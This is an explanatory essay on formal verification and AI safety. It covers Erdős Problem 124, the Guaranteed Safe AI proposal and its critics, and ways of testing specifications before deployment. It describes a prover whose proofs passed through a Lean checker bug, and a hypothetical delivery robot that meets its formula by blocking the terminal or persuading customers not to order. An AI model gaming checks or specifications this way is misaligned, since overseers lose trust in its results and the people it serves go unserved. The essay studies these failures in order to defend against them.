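Even with a perfect specification, there can be a gap in the checker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained by reinforcement learning, depended on a bug that let Lean report success without a complete check.

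### Erdős Problem 124

The best-known case of an AI system succeeding through a gap in a statement comes from mathematics. Choose some different whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Then list the powers of each:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, ...
- 1, 4, 16, 64, ...
- 1, 7, 49, 343, ...

Problem 124 asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once.

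Brown's criterion says that if the entries are in increasing order and each is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of some of the entries. Let N be the next entry. For each d, the powers already passed add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵐ is the next power of d and is at least N. The total over all the lists is therefore at least N − 1 times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1). Since that sum is at least 1, the total is at least N − 1, as the criterion requires.

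A 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li contains a harder version. In the Lean statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the sums may not use the entry 1, and the chosen numbers must have no common factor. Without the 1s, the short argument fails immediately because the smallest entry for 3, 4 and 7 is 3.

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave a Lean statement of the problem to Aristotle, which found a proof within hours. Later accounts describe the flaw in the statement differently. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended, while *Formal Conjectures* identifies the flaw as the extra assumption that Aristotle's proof did not need.

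These accounts appear to concern two separate flaws, an extra assumption wrongly added in the Lean translation and a condition missing from the English text. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev as saying that the formal statement faithfully captured the conjecture on the Erdős problems website, or a stronger form of it. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had omitted a key condition and that nobody noticed until Aristotle solved the problem.

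Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, gave more detail in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users. Erdős had posed the easier version in two problem collections in 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly, but called this speculation. Aristotle's proof solves the problem as worded in 1997 but apparently leaves the 1996 problem open.

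The evidence doesn't support saying that Aristotle "exploited" the gap, since it only had to prove the statement it received. A search for any valid proof will tend to find an easy one if one exists. The gap survived for 28 years mainly because, as Bloom pointed out, few people had seriously tried to solve the problem. Many specifications get as little attention before a system starts to optimize against them.

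### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on formal specifications. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
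- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model

One of the best arguments for this plan is that a proof covers every situation in the model. Tests cover only a sample, and an optimizing system that searches for shortcuts may find one in a situation that nobody tested. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues similarly that proofs of security properties can eliminate whole classes of vulnerabilities instead of patching them one by one. It predicts that AI coding agents will make such proofs much cheaper.

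Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that this has "just moved it around a bit" rather than solving the problem. Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather study the threats directly. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have known the practical limits of verification for decades and that people should be "extremely skeptical" of promises of strong near-term guarantees. A proponent replied, accepting most of Dickson's specific points but drawing a different conclusion, arguing that both the adversaries and the mathematical abilities of AI systems are likely to grow quickly.

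If the world model assumes that requests arrive whatever the delivery robot does, the verifier rejects a robot that parks at the terminal, because requests go unanswered. In a more accurate model, where a parked robot stops people from making requests, the verifier correctly certifies the same robot as meeting G(request implies F deliver). A better world model can therefore make a weak specification more dangerous, unless someone also improves the specification.

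This requirement is hard to meet for a system that deals with people. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's authors, asked how anyone could write a specification that keeps AI systems from exploiting human psychology. A system could prevent requests by persuading customers not to order, which is subtler than blocking a terminal and much harder to define.

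Proponents can point out that their verifier checks a finished policy, so the system does not have to be trained to maximize the specification. This reduces the optimization pressure, but an AI system that keeps proposing policies until one passes is still searching for any policy the specification accepts.

The largest programme based on these ideas has changed direction. Safeguarded AI, funded by the British research agency ARIA and first led by Dalrymple, had planned to support a general-purpose workflow for building such systems. ARIA (2025) reported that it had stopped selecting a team for that part and was expanding its work on mathematical tools to include software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. The revised plan, *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, includes research on how people and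 AI can write and review formal documents together.

Specifications are easier to write for the new applications, although this change is not evidence that the original idea fails. "The program never reads memory it should not" needs far fewer definitions than "the robot treats customers well". Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries also relied on a general rule like the first.

According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), formal methods could not yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave, though further work might help. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations from English into formal languages usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning, so proofs based on them may give false assurance.

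### Running the search before deployment

The search that makes weak formulas dangerous can also reveal their faults. Aristotle exposed the gap in Problem 124 within hours, and Tan's training run revealed specifications too weak to define their tasks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention other Erdős problems where AI provers revealed faults, including one whose formal statement required m, rather than n, to be nonzero. An engineer could train the delivery robot in a simulation, look for the policy that satisfies the formula with the least effort, correct the formula and train again.

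Somebody still has to look at what the system did. Tan's reward curve looked like ordinary progress, and only reading the programs revealed the problem. The very short proof of Problem 124 was a warning sign. A robot that ends every shift without a single request would also look suspicious, but one that discourages a tenth of its customers might not.

The simulation must also contain the loophole. If simulated customers place requests on a fixed schedule, training will not reveal that the robot can block the terminal. The robot will not learn to block it either, so the omission is harmless as long as the robot's policy stays fixed. It becomes dangerous if the robot keeps learning after deployment, or plans its actions using a more accurate model of people than the one in the simulation.

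A search that finds no shortcuts in the formula is more reassuring when a more capable system does the searching. If the deployed system is stronger than the one used for testing, it may find a shortcut that the tests missed, and each correction to the formula can create a new one. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing with the strongest system available and repeating the search whenever they change the formula or the system.
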